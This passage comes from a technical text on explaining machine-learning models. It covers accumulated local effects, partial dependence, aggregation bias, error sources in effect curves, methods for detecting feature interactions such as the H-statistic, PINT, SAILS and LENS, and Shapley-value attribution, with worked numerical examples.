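Wide intervals bring back some extrapolation and blur the shape of the curve. Narrow ones contain few rows, which makes the averages noisy and the curve ragged, and an empty interval has no average. Apley placed the boundaries at quantiles, which puts the same number of rows in each interval but makes the intervals wide where data are sparse. There is no standard number of intervals. He used 500 for census data on 30,162 people, or about 60 people in each, while *BRP-GABLE* (2026), a paper on a rule-based prediction framework, uses 20 for the curves of a survival model.

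The number of intervals hardly affects how long an accumulated curve takes to compute, because the model runs twice per row regardless. On the census data, where the model predicted whether a person earned over $50,000, one accumulated curve took about 9 seconds on a laptop. A partial dependence curve with only 100 points took about 9 minutes. The two methods gave nearly identical curves for this model, so the accumulated curve's only advantage here was speed.

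In the house example, each house's own curve is a straight line, so extra space adds the same amount to a given house however large it already is. The partial dependence is also straight, rising by 175 in every interval. The accumulated curve rises by 250, then 175, then 100, because its left part describes houses in expensive areas and its right part describes houses in cheap ones. Its slope at 180 m² is a fair estimate of what a little more space adds to houses of about that size, but the difference in its height between 60 and 180 m² is not an estimate of what an extension would add to a small house.

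Apley discusses the same issue for f = x1·x2, where both features are standard normal with correlation ρ. Partial dependence for x1 is zero, and the accumulated effect is a parabola, ρ·(x1² − 1)/2. (His 2016 text omits the division by 2, but the definition requires it.) The parabola is defensible because, when ρ is large and positive, raising x1 tends to raise the prediction where x1 is positive and lower it where x1 is negative. Apley considers the dispute largely academic because nobody should interpret the single-feature curves on their own when the interaction is this strong. Molnar and colleagues recommend accumulated effects for dependent features but mention the same criticism, that they can give unintuitive curves for simple linear models with interactions.

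### A single slope, and a cloud of points

Sometimes one number is enough. The marginal effect of a feature for one case is the slope of the prediction at that case's values, and the average marginal effect is its mean over all cases. Scholbeck and colleagues estimate the slope by moving the feature a small distance h in each direction:

(f(x + h, x_rest) − f(x − h, x_rest)) / 2h

Statisticians have long used average marginal effects to interpret models such as logistic regression, whose coefficients are not slopes on the probability scale. Because the change in the feature, h, is small, the method involves little extrapolation. In the house example, the average marginal effect of size is 3.5, or 3,500 euros per square metre. The method works badly for tree ensembles because their predictions move in steps, so a small change in a feature usually leaves the prediction unchanged.

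The average also discards the shape of the effect. If a model predicts x² and x is spread evenly between −1 and 1, the average marginal effect is zero, although there is no interaction and both curve methods would show the parabola.

A SHAP dependence plot has one dot per case, with the feature's value on the horizontal axis and its Shapley value (the feature's share of that prediction) on the vertical axis. With marginal masking, the dots for X1 lie on two lines with slopes of 1.5 and −1.5, because X1's Shapley value includes half of its interaction with X2.

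For the four-feature model, the other methods give:

| Method | X1 | X3 | X4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | flat | x3 | 2·x4 |
| Individual curves | slopes of 3 and −3 | slope of 1 | slope of 2 |
| Marginal plot | flat | 3·x3 | 2·x4 + tanh(x4) |
| Accumulated local effects | flat | x3 | 2·x4 |
| Average marginal effect | 0 | 1 | 2 |

### When the average describes nobody

Every method that averages over cases shows no effect for X1, even though changing X1 by one unit changes every prediction by 3. Researchers call this aggregation bias. The flat curve is a correct average, but it does not describe any case in the data. Accumulated local effects avoid unrealistic combinations of features, but they have the same problem because they still average over the cases in each interval.

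An average curve can be misleading even when the effects it averages don't cancel out completely. In the bicycle model, the average curve for the hour of the day has a different shape from the model's predictions for both working days and other days.

Goldstein and colleagues fitted a flexible tree-based model to data from the 156 patients in a clinical trial on depression who had received either cognitive therapy or the drug paroxetine. The model predicted their symptom scores after 15 weeks. The partial dependence on treatment was flat, meaning that the average prediction was about the same for both treatments. But the individual curves showed that switching a patient from therapy to the drug changed the predicted score by anything from 3 points lower to 3 points higher on the Hamilton depression scale, a spread of almost 20 percent of the observed range of scores. The model generally predicted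 better results from therapy for married patients and from the drug for unmarried ones.

So an average curve should come with at least a sample of the individual curves. If the individual curves are roughly parallel, the average loses little information. Otherwise, one can colour them by a second feature, as Goldstein and colleagues did with marital status, or draw separate averages for groups of cases, known as regional effect curves.

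### How wrong an estimated curve can be

Even an average curve that describes its cases well is an estimate from limited data. Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*, compare the estimated curve with the one that the true, data-generating function would give. They split the expected squared error at each point into a squared bias and two variances, and then split the bias again:

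| Part of the error | Where it comes from | Partial dependence | Accumulated local effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model bias | The learning method is systematically wrong | Average error of the predictions | Average error of the local differences |
| Estimation bias | The estimate is systematically off the model's own curve | None on held-out data | Intervals that are too wide or empty |
| Model variance | Other training data would give another model | At most the average variance of the predictions | Limited by the variance of the local differences |
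| Estimation variance | Other rows would give another average | Shrinks in proportion to 1/n | Depends on the number of rows per interval |

Someone who only wants to describe one particular model can ignore model bias and model variance.

The variance of a partial dependence estimate at a point is the variance of the individual curves there, divided by n. After centring, the curves differ only because of interactions. X4 has no interactions in the four-feature model, so a single row gives its slope exactly. For X1, the estimated curve is 3·x1 times the sample average of X2, which is rarely exactly zero. With 100 rows, its standard error at x1 = 1 is 0.3, so one could easily mistake chance for a weak effect.

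Heiß and colleagues then tested which rows one should use. Analysts disagree about this, because the training data are usually the larger set but the model may have overfitted to them. The experiment had three simulated settings, two sample sizes (1,250 and 10,000) and two kinds of model. One was a generalized additive model, which sums smooth functions of single features and pairs, and the other was XGBoost, a boosted tree ensemble. Each came in a well-tuned and a deliberately overfitted version. They repeated every combination 30 times with new data and computed the curves in three ways:

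- They trained on all the rows and used the same rows for the curve.
- They trained on 80 percent and used the remaining 20 percent for the curve.
- They used five-fold cross-validation, which trains five models, computes each one's curve on the fifth of the data it has not seen, and averages the five curves.

In one setting the true function is x1 + x2²/2 + x1·x2, with a correlation of 0.9 between x1 and x2. These are the mean squared errors of the curve for x1, for the well-tuned models and 1,250 rows:

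| Curve and model | Training data | Held-out data | Cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence, additive model | 0.0051 | 0.0089 | 0.0053 |
| Accumulated local effects, additive model | 0.0022 | 0.0148 | 0.0103 |
| Partial dependence, XGBoost | 0.2807 | 0.3008 | 0.2950 |
| Accumulated local effects, XGBoost | 0.0162 | 0.0471 | 0.0315 |

Held-out data did worst in every row of the table, mostly because the sample was small. Only 250 of the 1,250 rows remain for estimating the curve, which leaves two or three per interval on a grid of 100 points. About 8 percent of the intervals would be empty by chance. The experiment therefore shows that holding rows back hurts the estimate more than it helps, but not that a held-out row is less useful than a training row. Heiß and colleagues found no systematic bias from using training data for partial dependence, even with overfitted models.

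An effect curve depends only on the model's predictions, not on the true outcomes, which an overfitted model has partly memorized. Accuracy on the training data can be misleading because it compares the predictions with those memorized outcomes.

The partial dependence of XGBoost has a much larger error than anything else in the table, and the choice of rows barely changes it. Almost all of this error is bias, and the error was still about 0.18 with 10,000 rows. The likely cause is extrapolation, since the additive model can represent the true function and continue it into regions without data, whereas trees cannot. The errors of the two kinds of curve are not strictly comparable, because each has its own true curve, but the gap is wide enough to matter more than the question the experiment was designed to answer.

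Cross-validation helped most with overfitted models. For the partial dependence of x2 in the same setting, the variance for overfitted XGBoost was 0.23 on training data and 0.13 with cross-validation. In another setting, the variance of an accumulated curve was 1.02 on training data, 4.66 on held-out data and 0.66 with cross-validation. The improvement comes largely from averaging five models, so the result describes the curve that the learning method tends to produce. An auditor explaining one deployed model would still need that model's own curve.

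Heiß and colleagues conclude that using training data is safe in practice and often preferable, and they suggest cross-validation as an alternative when overfitting is a concern. They tested only a few features and two kinds of model, so the advice is less certain for large neural networks or models with hundreds of features.

### From the model to the world

A curve that accurately describes a model is only as reliable about the world as the model is, so the obvious check is the model's error on new data. Molnar and colleagues fitted three models to simulated data for which the true effects were known. A linear model had high error on both training and test data, and it showed straight lines where the true effects were curved. A random forest did well on its training data but much worse on test data, and its curves were noisy, especially at the ends. A support vector machine had low error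 on both, and its curves were closest to the true effects.

A model needs a low test error before its curves can support claims about the world, but a low test error is not enough. Apley repeated his experiment with neural networks, adding a little noise to the outcome and drawing new data 50 times. The networks explained between 96.5 and 97.5 percent of the variance in cross-validation, about as much as the noise allowed. Many of their partial dependence curves were still so inaccurate that he considered them of little use, while the accumulated curves were close to the truth every time. The test points came from the same narrow band as the training points, so the test error did not measure the accuracy of predictions outside it. Claims about the world should therefore rest only on the parts of a curve that are supported by data.

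A partial dependence curve can also suggest an effect by chance. Molnar and colleagues trained a random forest on 100 rows of simulated data in which the outcome did not depend on X1. A single curve for X1 could still suggest that it did, and only refitting the forest on new samples showed how much the curve varied. With real data, one can approximate new samples by resampling the rows, then refit the model on them.

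Goldstein and colleagues devised a visual test for whether non-parallel individual curves reflect a real interaction. They fit a model without the interaction, make 19 artificial datasets by reshuffling its errors, train the original kind of model on each, and plot the curves. If a viewer can pick out the plot from the real data among the 20, the result is significant at the 5 percent level. In the depression trial, the real plot stood out. For the wines, the real plot was easy to confuse with one of the others, so the evidence for an interaction with pH was modest.

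A curve that passes all these checks describes how average outcomes differ between cases that differ in one feature and agree on the others in the model. We need further assumptions about causes to conclude from it what would happen if someone changed the feature. If larger houses tend to have larger gardens and the model has no feature for gardens, the curve for size will include part of the value of the garden. Randomly assigning a treatment removes this problem, because patients who get the drug then do not otherwise differ systematically from those who get therapy.

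Including too many features can also make these curves misleading. If X3 causes X4 in the four-feature model, the partial dependence and accumulated curves for X3 leave out the part of X3's effect that runs through X4, because both methods hold X4 fixed.

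## Detecting and measuring interactions

When a feature's individual curves are not parallel, the feature interacts with something, but the curves alone don't show with what or how strongly. To examine one pair, we set both features and average over the rest. This gives a joint surface F_jk(a, b), the average prediction when feature j is a and feature k is b in every row. The two features do not interact if the surface is a constant plus two curves:

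F_jk(a, b) = c + α(a) + β(b)

The curves can have any shape. Gao and Sun (2026), in *Beyond Interaction Scores*, illustrate the test with a surface of six cells, to which the last two columns add the residuals:

| | x2 = 0 | x2 = 1 | Effect of x2 | Residual, x2 = 0 | Residual, x2 = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 = 1 | 100 | 120 | 20 | 6.7 | −6.7 |
| x1 = 2 | 90 | 110 | 20 | 6.7 | −6.7 |
| x1 = 3 | 70 | 130 | 60 | −13.3 | 13.3 |

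Raising x2 adds 20 in the first two rows and 60 in the last, so no sum of one curve for x1 and one for x2 can reproduce the table. If the bottom right cell were 90, the table would be additive, though the effect of x1 would still be nonlinear.

The residuals measure the departure from additivity. To compute each one, we subtract the cell's row mean and column mean from its value, then add back the overall mean. One unusual cell produces residuals in all six cells because it also shifts the means. The average squared residual, which Gao and Sun call the interaction energy, is 89 here.

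In the four-feature model, f = 3·X1·X2 + X3 + 2·X4, the surface for X3 and X4 is a + 2·b, where a and b are the values of the two features. This surface is the sum of two curves, one for each feature. The surface for X1 and X2 is 3·a·b, which can't be written as such a sum.

Because the surface is an average, it can be additive even when the model is not. For example, if a model is the product of three independent features that each average zero, the surface for any two of them is flat, although those two interact in nearly every row.

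### Additive on one scale only

Suppose a model predicts loan defaults. The log-odds of default are −4 for an applicant with low debt and no missed payments. High debt and a missed payment each add 2. The table shows the log-odds, with the probability in brackets.

| | Low debt | High debt |
|---|---|---|
| No missed payment | −4 (1.8%) | −2 (11.9%) |
| Missed payment | −2 (11.9%) | 0 (50.0%) |

The log-odds are additive by construction, but the probabilities have an interaction of 50.0 − 11.9 − 11.9 + 1.8 = 28 percentage points. With the same two coefficients, the interaction would be zero if the starting log-odds were −2 instead of −4, and −28 points if they were 0. Whether debt and missed payments interact in probability therefore depends on how risky the applicants are to begin with.

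The appropriate scale depends on how the result will be used. A lender who wants to know how many more loans will fail needs probabilities. An insurer who sets premiums by multiplying factors needs the logarithm of the claim rate, which is the scale Gao and Sun use to measure interactions in motor insurance. A report of an interaction should state the scale, since many tools use log-odds for classifiers without making this obvious.

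Changing the scale of the output cannot remove every interaction. In the four-feature model, raising X1 raises the prediction when X2 is 1 and lowers it when X2 is −1. Any increasing transformation preserves those directions, but in an additive model the direction of X1's effect cannot depend on X2.

### The H-statistic

Jerome Friedman and Bogdan Popescu turned the additivity test into a score in 2008. Their H-statistic compares the joint surface with the partial dependence curves of the two features, after centring all three to average zero:

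H²_jk = Σ (PD_jk − PD_j − PD_k)² / Σ PD_jk²

Both sums run over the rows of the data. The numerator is the part of the surface that the two curves cannot account for, and the denominator is the total variation of the surface. There is also a version for one feature against all the others, which Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*, give as:

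H²_j = Σ (f − PD_j − PD_rest)² / Σ f²

Here PD_rest is the partial dependence on all the other features together, and f is also centred. The four-feature model gives these values:

| Score | Joint function | Separate functions | H² |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 with X2 | 3·x1·x2 | 0 and 0 | 9/9 = 1 |
| X3 with X4 | x3 + 2·x4 | x3 and 2·x4 | 0/13 = 0 |
| X1 with X3 | x3 | 0 and x3 | 0/1 = 0 |
| X1 with all others | f | 0 and x3 + 2·x4 | 9/22 = 0.41 |

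The zero for X3 and X4 depends on marginal masking, which partial dependence uses. With conditional masking, the same formula would give this pair about 0.52, because the redundancy between the two features would count as interaction.

H² can be large when the joint effect is tiny, because the denominator shrinks along with the numerator. If the coefficient of X1·X2 were 0.003 instead of 3, the pair would still score 1. H² can also be small for a real interaction if one of the features has a strong effect of its own. In Gao and Sun's example, 10·x1 + x1·x2 with features that are 1 or −1, the interaction scores only 1/101. If a fitted model also contains x3·x4, even with a tiny coefficient, that pair scores 1 and ranks first.

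The version that measures one feature's interaction with all the others avoids the first problem because its denominator is the variance of the predictions. If the coefficient were 0.003, the score of X1 would fall from 0.41 to less than a millionth.

Gao and Sun tested how much the denominator matters by fitting XGBoost models to twelve functions with known interactions, using 10,000 rows and 32 repetitions for each. The top 15 pairs ranked by H² included 48 percent of the true pairs. Ranking by the numerator alone raised this to 88 percent. Most of the false pairs near the top of the H² ranking joined two features that had no influence. The numerator is therefore the better score for ranking pairs, and the ratio is useful mainly for describing a surface already known to matter.

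H² has the same extrapolation problem as partial dependence when features are correlated. It is also slow, because the three functions must each be evaluated at n rows, and each evaluation averages over n rows. With 1,000 rows, one pair of features can require up to three million model predictions.

### Differences and derivatives

Apley's accumulated local effects extend to pairs of features and avoid most of the extrapolation. We lay a grid over the two features and run the model at the four corners of each row's own cell, leaving the other features unchanged. We then compute the same kind of difference from the four predictions that we used to get 60 from the four house prices. We average these differences within each cell, accumulate them along both axes and remove the part due to either feature alone. The result is the second-order accumulated local effect, a surface that shows only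 the interaction.

For X1 and X2, the difference is 6w in every row when the X1 interval has width w and X2 has a single interval from −1 to 1. These differences accumulate to 3·x1·x2. For X3 and X4, the difference is zero in every cell.

The method needs enough rows in each cell. A 20 by 20 grid has 400 cells, so a dataset of 1,000 rows has an average of 2.5 rows per cell, and if the two features are correlated, many cells are empty. Heiß, Herbinger and colleagues (2026), in *SAILS*, write that the contour plots are hard to interpret and that the user has to know which pair of features to plot.

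For a smooth model, shrinking the cell turns the four-corner difference into a mixed derivative, which shows how the slope in one feature changes with another. Two features interact if

E[(∂²f / ∂xj ∂xk)²] > 0

The 2021 survey by Tsang and colleagues traces the use of mixed derivatives from logit and probit models in 2003 to small neural networks with smooth activation functions in 2006. Most later networks use the ReLU function, which is zero for negative inputs and a straight line for positive ones. These networks are therefore piecewise linear, so their second derivatives are zero wherever they exist, even if the features interact strongly. Tree ensembles have the same problem because their predictions change in steps.

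Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, deal with this by replacing ReLU after training with a smooth curve of nearly the same shape. They also describe a second problem. Suppose a network has learned to give a high output when exactly one of two switches is on. Its output is nearly flat around each of the four possible inputs, so the mixed derivative there is close to zero even though the switches interact.

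Their solution, Integrated Hessians, collects the mixed derivatives along the way from a baseline x′ to the case x:

Γ_jk(x) = (xj − x′j)·(xk − x′k) · ∫∫ αβ · ∂²f(x′ + αβ(x − x′)) / ∂xj ∂xk dα dβ

Both integrals run from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients explains a prediction by adding up slopes along the same path. The formula comes from applying that method to its own output. The values for all ordered pairs of features, including each feature paired with itself, add up to f(x) − f(x′).

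For the term 3·x1·x2 and a baseline of zero, the mixed derivative is 3 everywhere and the double integral of αβ is 1/4. So Γ_12 and Γ_21 are each 0.75·x1·x2, and together they account for half of the interaction. The other half goes to Γ_11 and Γ_22, which Janizek and colleagues interpret as main effects, although neither X1 nor X2 has a main effect in this model.

One test of how well Integrated Hessians ranks pairs of interacting features used a three-layer network fitted to simulated data with ten independent features and 20 interactions. The test removed the highest-ranked interactions from the data, retrained the network and recorded how quickly its error grew. Integrated Hessians identified the largest interactions in fewer removals than methods based on the network's weights or on the derivative at the case being explained. Only an approximate Shapley interaction index, which is much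 slower to compute, performed comparably.

Archipelago, from Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, needs no derivatives, so it works on any model. For features j and k, it compares four inputs in which each of the two has either the value of the case or the value of a baseline:

ω_jk = [(f(both) − f(only j) − f(only k) + f(neither)) / (hj·hk)]²

"Only j" means that j has the case's value and k has the baseline's, and hj and hk are the distances between each feature's case and baseline values. The other features need values too, and with many features there are too many combinations to try. Archipelago uses only two of these contexts, one with all the other features at their case values and one with all of them at their baseline values, and averages the results. For X1 and X2, both contexts give 3² = 9, and for X3 and X4, both give zero.

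Tsang and colleagues justify the shortcut by assuming that values from the case and values from the baseline do not combine in larger interactions. This is plausible when the baseline is an empty word but less plausible for tabular data. Suppose a rule applies only if features 1 and 2 are on and features 3 and 4 are off, and that all four features are on in the case and off in the baseline. Archipelago detects an interaction between 1 and 2 and another between 3 and 4, but none between the two pairs. It would therefore report two separate interactions instead of a single interaction among all four features.

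| Measure | What it needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| H-statistic | Predictions and a sample of rows | Pairs with strong main effects; interactions that average out |
| Second-order accumulated effects | Predictions and rows throughout the grid | Anything in empty cells; interactions that average out |
| Mixed derivative at the case | A smooth model | Interactions where the output is locally flat |
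| Integrated Hessians | A smooth model and a baseline | Part of an interaction, which it counts as main effects |
| Archipelago | Predictions and a baseline | Interactions that mix values of the case and the baseline |

### Shuffling the target

A fitted model is almost never exactly additive, even when the true function is, because it also fits noise. Herbinger and colleagues found H-statistics above zero for a feature that had no influence and no correlation with the others, and note that nobody has established what counts as a high or low value. Testing many pairs also produces more false positives. With 50 features there are 1,225 pairs, so a test at the 5 percent level would flag about 61 of them on average even if no features interacted. Interpreting a score therefore requires a null distribution, meaning the distribution of values it would take if there were no interactions.

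Herbinger and colleagues estimate one with a procedure called PINT (permutation-based interaction detection). For each feature, it measures how far the individual curves spread around their average once each curve has been centred on its own mean. It can also use accumulated local effects or Shapley values instead of individual curves. The steps are:

1. Measure the spread for every feature in the original model.
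2. Shuffle the target across the rows, which removes its relationship to the features but keeps the correlations among them.
3. Train the same kind of model on the shuffled data and measure the spread again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, typically 100 or 200 times.
5. Flag a feature if its original spread exceeds 95 percent of the shuffled ones.

The PINT paper describes the method as a detection procedure, not a formal test. Shuffling the target removes main effects as well as interactions, whereas real data without interactions usually still have main effects. The paper proves that the false positive rate stays below the chosen level as long as the learning method is no more likely to find a spurious interaction in the real data than in shuffled data. This condition can fail when features are strongly dependent.

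In the main experiment with PINT, the target was β·x1·x2 plus noise with variance 1. The data had 500 rows and four independent features, and the model was a support vector machine. The experiment was repeated 1,000 times for each of 13 values of β. At β = 0, PINT flagged each feature in about 5 percent of runs, as it should. As β increased towards 3, it flagged x1 and x2 in nearly every run and the two irrelevant features in almost none.

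A harder test used the function x1 + x2 + x3 − 2·x1·x2, where x3 is a noisy copy of x2 and so could seem to interact with x1. The data also included an irrelevant feature, x4. In 30 repetitions with 300 rows and 30 with 500, PINT never flagged x3 or x4, and it missed x1 or x2 only in a few runs that used accumulated effects.

They also applied PINT to a random forest trained on the Capital Bikeshare data, using 200 shuffles. It flagged the hour and the working day. The other eight features had p-values close to 1, so nearly every forest trained on shuffled rental counts showed more spread for them than the original did. The shuffling probably makes PINT too strict, because it turns all the variation in rentals into noise and gives the shuffled forests far more noise to fit than the original had. The original forest could still contain weak interactions, for example involving temperature,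 that produce less spread than the noise does in the shuffled forests.

PINT also doesn't identify which other features a feature interacts with. In the bicycle model only two features passed the test, so the pair is obvious, but with five or six, one would need another method to find out which ones interact with each other.

### Testing the slopes

SAILS identifies which features interact with a chosen feature. Like accumulated local effects, it divides the chosen feature's range into intervals and computes each row's slope across the interval that contains it. Within a narrow interval, these slopes can differ between rows only because of interactions. In the four-feature model, the slope for X1 is 3·x2, so it varies only with X2. The slope for X4 is 2 in every row.

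In each interval, SAILS fits a generalized additive model that predicts the slopes from the other features, with one spline (a flexible smooth curve) for each. An F-test then checks whether each spline differs from zero. SAILS then combines each feature's p-values across intervals and corrects for the number of features.

Heiß and colleagues call the resulting p-values heuristic. The F-test assumes independent random errors, but the slopes are computed directly from the model and contain no random error. The splines are also penalized for roughness, which the standard test does not account for. In effect, the null hypothesis is that the model is additive, which is almost never true, so with enough rows even a trivial interaction could become significant.

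Heiß and colleagues trained XGBoost on hourly electricity consumption data from Tetouan, Morocco, and chose solar radiation as the feature of interest. All six other features passed, with values from about 10⁻¹⁰ for wind speed to about 10⁻²⁵⁰ for the hour of the day. These values may help to rank the features, but they don't show which interactions would reappear in another year's data.

The main simulation results have a similar limitation. They come from applying SAILS to the true function instead of a fitted model, so they do not show how well it can tell a real interaction from fitted noise. The simulations used x1, five features that interacted with it in different ways, and three irrelevant features, with 1,000 rows and 30 repetitions. SAILS detected the five interacting features and produced very few false positives, even when one of the irrelevant features had a correlation of about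 0.85 with x1. Adding three-way and larger interactions made it slightly less accurate.

SAILS is more useful for showing the form of an interaction. If the splines for a partner coincide in every interval, the interaction is linear in the chosen feature, as it is for X1 and X2. If the splines differ only by a scaling factor, the interaction is a product of two curves. These criteria classified every interaction correctly in the simulations with independent features and only pairwise interactions. For Tetouan, the plots showed that predicted daytime consumption was higher when radiation was low, probably because people turn on the lights when it is overcast.

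### Fitting the model twice

Gao and Sun start from the idea that a real interaction should appear again in a model trained on different data. Their method, LENS, divides the rows into three equal parts. It trains one model on the first part and another of the same kind on the second, and uses the third to compare them. For each pair of features, it computes the table of residuals in both models, r1 and r2, and then the share of the first pattern that the second model reproduces:

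θ = ⟨r1, r2⟩ / ⟨r1, r1⟩

The angle brackets mean the average of the cell-by-cell products. θ is 1 if the second model has the same table and close to 0 if its table is unrelated.

Two models of the same kind can share a faint pattern that comes from the learning method, so a high θ is not enough. LENS therefore multiplies θ by the pair's strength in the first model (the square root of its interaction energy). This reproduced strength must significantly exceed three thresholds: a quarter of the pair's own strength, a quarter of the typical strength over all pairs, and 2 percent of the standard deviation of the predictions. LENS then applies a single multiple-testing correction across all pairs.

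Gao and Sun ran one simulation with 20,000 rows, 50 features and three true interactions, and another in which the true function was additive, with no interactions. They repeated each 20 times, comparing LENS with DIAMOND, which uses artificial copies of the features as a control group, and with H² tested against 100 refitted models. All three methods used XGBoost.

| Method | Share of the three true pairs found | Share of reported pairs that were false | Runs with a false pair when nothing interacts |
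|---|---|---|---|
| LENS | 100% | 1% | 10% |
| DIAMOND | 93% | 18% | 90% |
| H² with refitting | 100% | 96% | 100% |

On ten standard benchmark functions, LENS returned no false pairs but found only 62 percent of the true ones with XGBoost. Gao and Sun report that it found 91 percent of the pairs whose strength was at least 2 percent of the spread of the predictions. LENS uses that same cut-off as its detection threshold, which makes the result look better. With a cut-off of 1 percent, LENS found 76 to 81 percent of the pairs, depending on the type of model, and DIAMOND found 38 percent.

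The pairs LENS reports depend more on the threshold, which sets how small an interaction to ignore, than on the significance test. On simulated data, changing the significance level from 0.01 to 0.2 altered none of the lists of pairs, because thousands of comparison rows make the random error very small. Lowering the threshold from 2 to 1 percent made LENS report a pair for XGBoost in a third of the runs without interactions.

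French motor insurance data show what the second model contributes. The data contain 678,013 policies with nine features, which form 36 pairs. In the first of five random splits, the strongest interaction was between vehicle age and brand, and the second model reproduced 78 percent of it. Most of this interaction came from new cars of one brand, which had 0.45 claims per policy-year, compared with 0.08 for older cars of the same brand. The interaction between vehicle age and region was the fifth strongest, so a ranking by strength alone would have kept it, but the second model reproduced only 3 percent of it. Both models had learned regional corrections for new cars, but the corrections did not match.

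LENS kept 12 of the 36 pairs on average. Adding the kept pairs to an additive model gave 90 percent of the improvement in accuracy from adding all 36.

Replication removes patterns that depend on the sample but not those that the learning method produces every time. Gao and Sun simulated an interaction between two features and added a noisy copy of each. LENS with XGBoost reported the true pair and two false pairs involving the copies in 19 of 20 runs. With a neural network, it reported only the true pair in 56 of 60 runs. XGBoost had used the copies, so its false pairs were interactions in the model but not in the process that generated the data. LENS also needs more data, since each model trains on only a third of the rows.

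### Too many sets to test

The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features, and the number of larger sets grows much faster. Fifty features form 1,225 pairs, 19,600 triples and about 10¹⁵ sets of all sizes, so refitting a model for every test quickly becomes impractical. If a test ranks the real score among the scores from refitted models, the smallest p-value that B refits can give is 1/(B + 1). Gao and Sun calculate that keeping three pairs out of 1,225 would therefore take about 63,000 refits, or about five days on their hardware. LENS took four minutes because it fits only two models, which it then runs about 1.7 billion times.

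Screening single features first reduces the number of pairs to test. If PINT selects 10 of the 50 features, only 45 pairs remain. PINT uses the same shuffled models for every feature.

Tsang and colleagues note in their 2021 survey that a set of features can interact only if all its subsets do, which makes larger sets easier to search. A search can start with pairs and consider a triple only if all three of its pairs interact. Archipelago uses a cruder version of this rule and merges any interacting pairs that share a feature. The merging is fast, but it puts features 1, 2 and 3 in one set if 1 interacts with 2 and 2 with 3, even if 1 and 3 do not interact. The subset rule applies to the model itself, not to averaged surfaces. For the product of three features that each average zero, the averaged surface of every pair is flat, so a search that started from the H-statistic of pairs would never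 reach the triple.

Other methods avoid testing sets one at a time. The lasso can fit many interaction terms at once and shrink most of their coefficients to zero, but it finds only terms specified in advance, such as products. Neural Interaction Detection looks for features with strong weights to the same hidden unit of a network. It doesn't need a list of candidates, but it works only on plain feed-forward networks. Janizek and colleagues note that it cannot handle convolutions or self-attention.

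Statisticians have also used the importance of individual features to limit the search. The survey attributes to Hamada and Wu (1992) the view that an interaction is important only if at least one of its features is. When this holds, there are far fewer interactions to check, but in the four-feature model neither X1 nor X2 has a main effect, so such a search would miss the model's only interaction.

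## Dividing an interaction among the features that share it

A single score for a feature has to deal with its interactions in one of the three ways that Fumagalli and colleagues call pure, partial and full influence. We can calculate all three from masked predictions:

- Pure influence is the change in the prediction when we restore feature i while all the other features stay masked.
- Full influence is the change when we mask feature i while all the others keep their values.
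- Partial influence is the Shapley value, the average change from restoring feature i over all orders of restoring the features.

They illustrate the difference with the model x1 + x2 + x3 + x1·x2 + x1·x2·x3, where the features are independent and average zero, so each term is one component. The score of feature 1 includes the terms that contain x1 with these weights:

| Influence of feature 1 | x1 | x1·x2 | x1·x2·x3 |
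|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Partial | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Full | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If all three features equal 1, the prediction is 5 and the average prediction is 0. The three pure scores add up to 3, because they omit both interactions. The full scores add up to 8, because they count the two-feature interaction twice and the three-feature interaction three times. Only the partial scores, 11/6, 11/6 and 4/3, add up to 5, the difference between the prediction and the average.

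Centred partial dependence measures pure influence. Occlusion measures full influence by replacing one feature with a baseline value and recording how much the prediction changes. SHAP measures partial influence.

The choice can determine whether a feature appears important. Fumagalli and colleagues applied the same definitions to the variance of an XGBoost model's predictions for California house prices. Median income had almost no pure influence but a strong full influence, mainly through interactions with latitude and longitude.

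### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley proposed his value in the early 1950s as a way to divide the earnings of a group among its members. In SHAP, the members are the features, and the earnings are the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. For the big house in a good location, that difference is 290 − 190 = 100, and there are only two orders to consider:

| Order | Size adds | Location adds |
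|---|---|---|
| Size first | 245 − 190 = 55 | 290 − 245 = 45 |
| Location first | 290 − 220 = 70 | 220 − 190 = 30 |
| Average | 62.5 | 37.5 |

The main effects are 55 and 30, so each feature also receives half of the interaction component of 15. The same happens with larger interactions. A component enters the total only when we restore the last of its features, and that feature then gets all of it. Over all orders, each feature in the set is last equally often, so the Shapley value of feature i is

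φ_i = the sum of f_S / |S| over all sets S that contain i

where |S| is the number of features in S.

The usual argument for this rule is that no other rule satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to the prediction minus the average prediction.
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every set get the same score.
- Dummy: a feature that never adds anything gets zero.
- Linearity: the scores for the sum of two models are the sums of their scores.

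Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025) argue in *Beyond Shapley Values* that only efficiency matters for explaining a model. The axioms concern how to divide the masked predictions among the features, not whether those predictions were worth dividing. Many other rules are efficient too. If we always restored size first, the scores for the big house would be 55 and 45, which also add up to 100 but give location the entire interaction. Nothing in the model shows that one split is right and the other wrong. An equal split is a reasonable convention when there is no reason to favour either feature. When causal relations among the features are known, one variant chooses orders that reflect them.

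Il Idrissi and colleagues also consider the sharing rule less important than the choice of masking. The house price example supports this view, since a different order moves the score of size from 62.5 to 55 or 70, whereas baseline masking with a small house in a good location moves it to 140. But one of their own examples is evidence against it. They use conditional masking to divide the variance of the predictions of the model X1 + X2, where an unused feature X3 has a correlation of ρ with X1. At ρ = 0.9, the Shapley shares are 30 percent for X1, 50 percent for X2 and 20 percent for X3. Proportional marginal effects, a rule that favours features that still add something after all the others, gives shares of 50, 50 and 0 percent from the same quantities.

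### What the four scores leave out

In the four-feature model f = 3·X1·X2 + X3 + 2·X4, SHAP with marginal masking gives 1.5·x1·x2 to X1, the same to X2, x3 to X3 and 2·x4 to X4. When x1, x2 and x3 are all 1 and x4 is 0.75, the prediction is 5.5 and the scores are 1.5, 1.5, 1 and 1.5.

Two other models have the same prediction and the same four scores for this case, but they respond differently when a feature changes:

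| Model | Change if X1 becomes 0 | Change if X2 becomes −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3·X1·X2 + X3 + 2·X4 | −3 | −6 |
| 1.5·X1 + 1.5·X2 + X3 + 2·X4 | −1.5 | −3 |
| 4·X1·X4 + 1.5·X2 + X3 | −3 | −3 |

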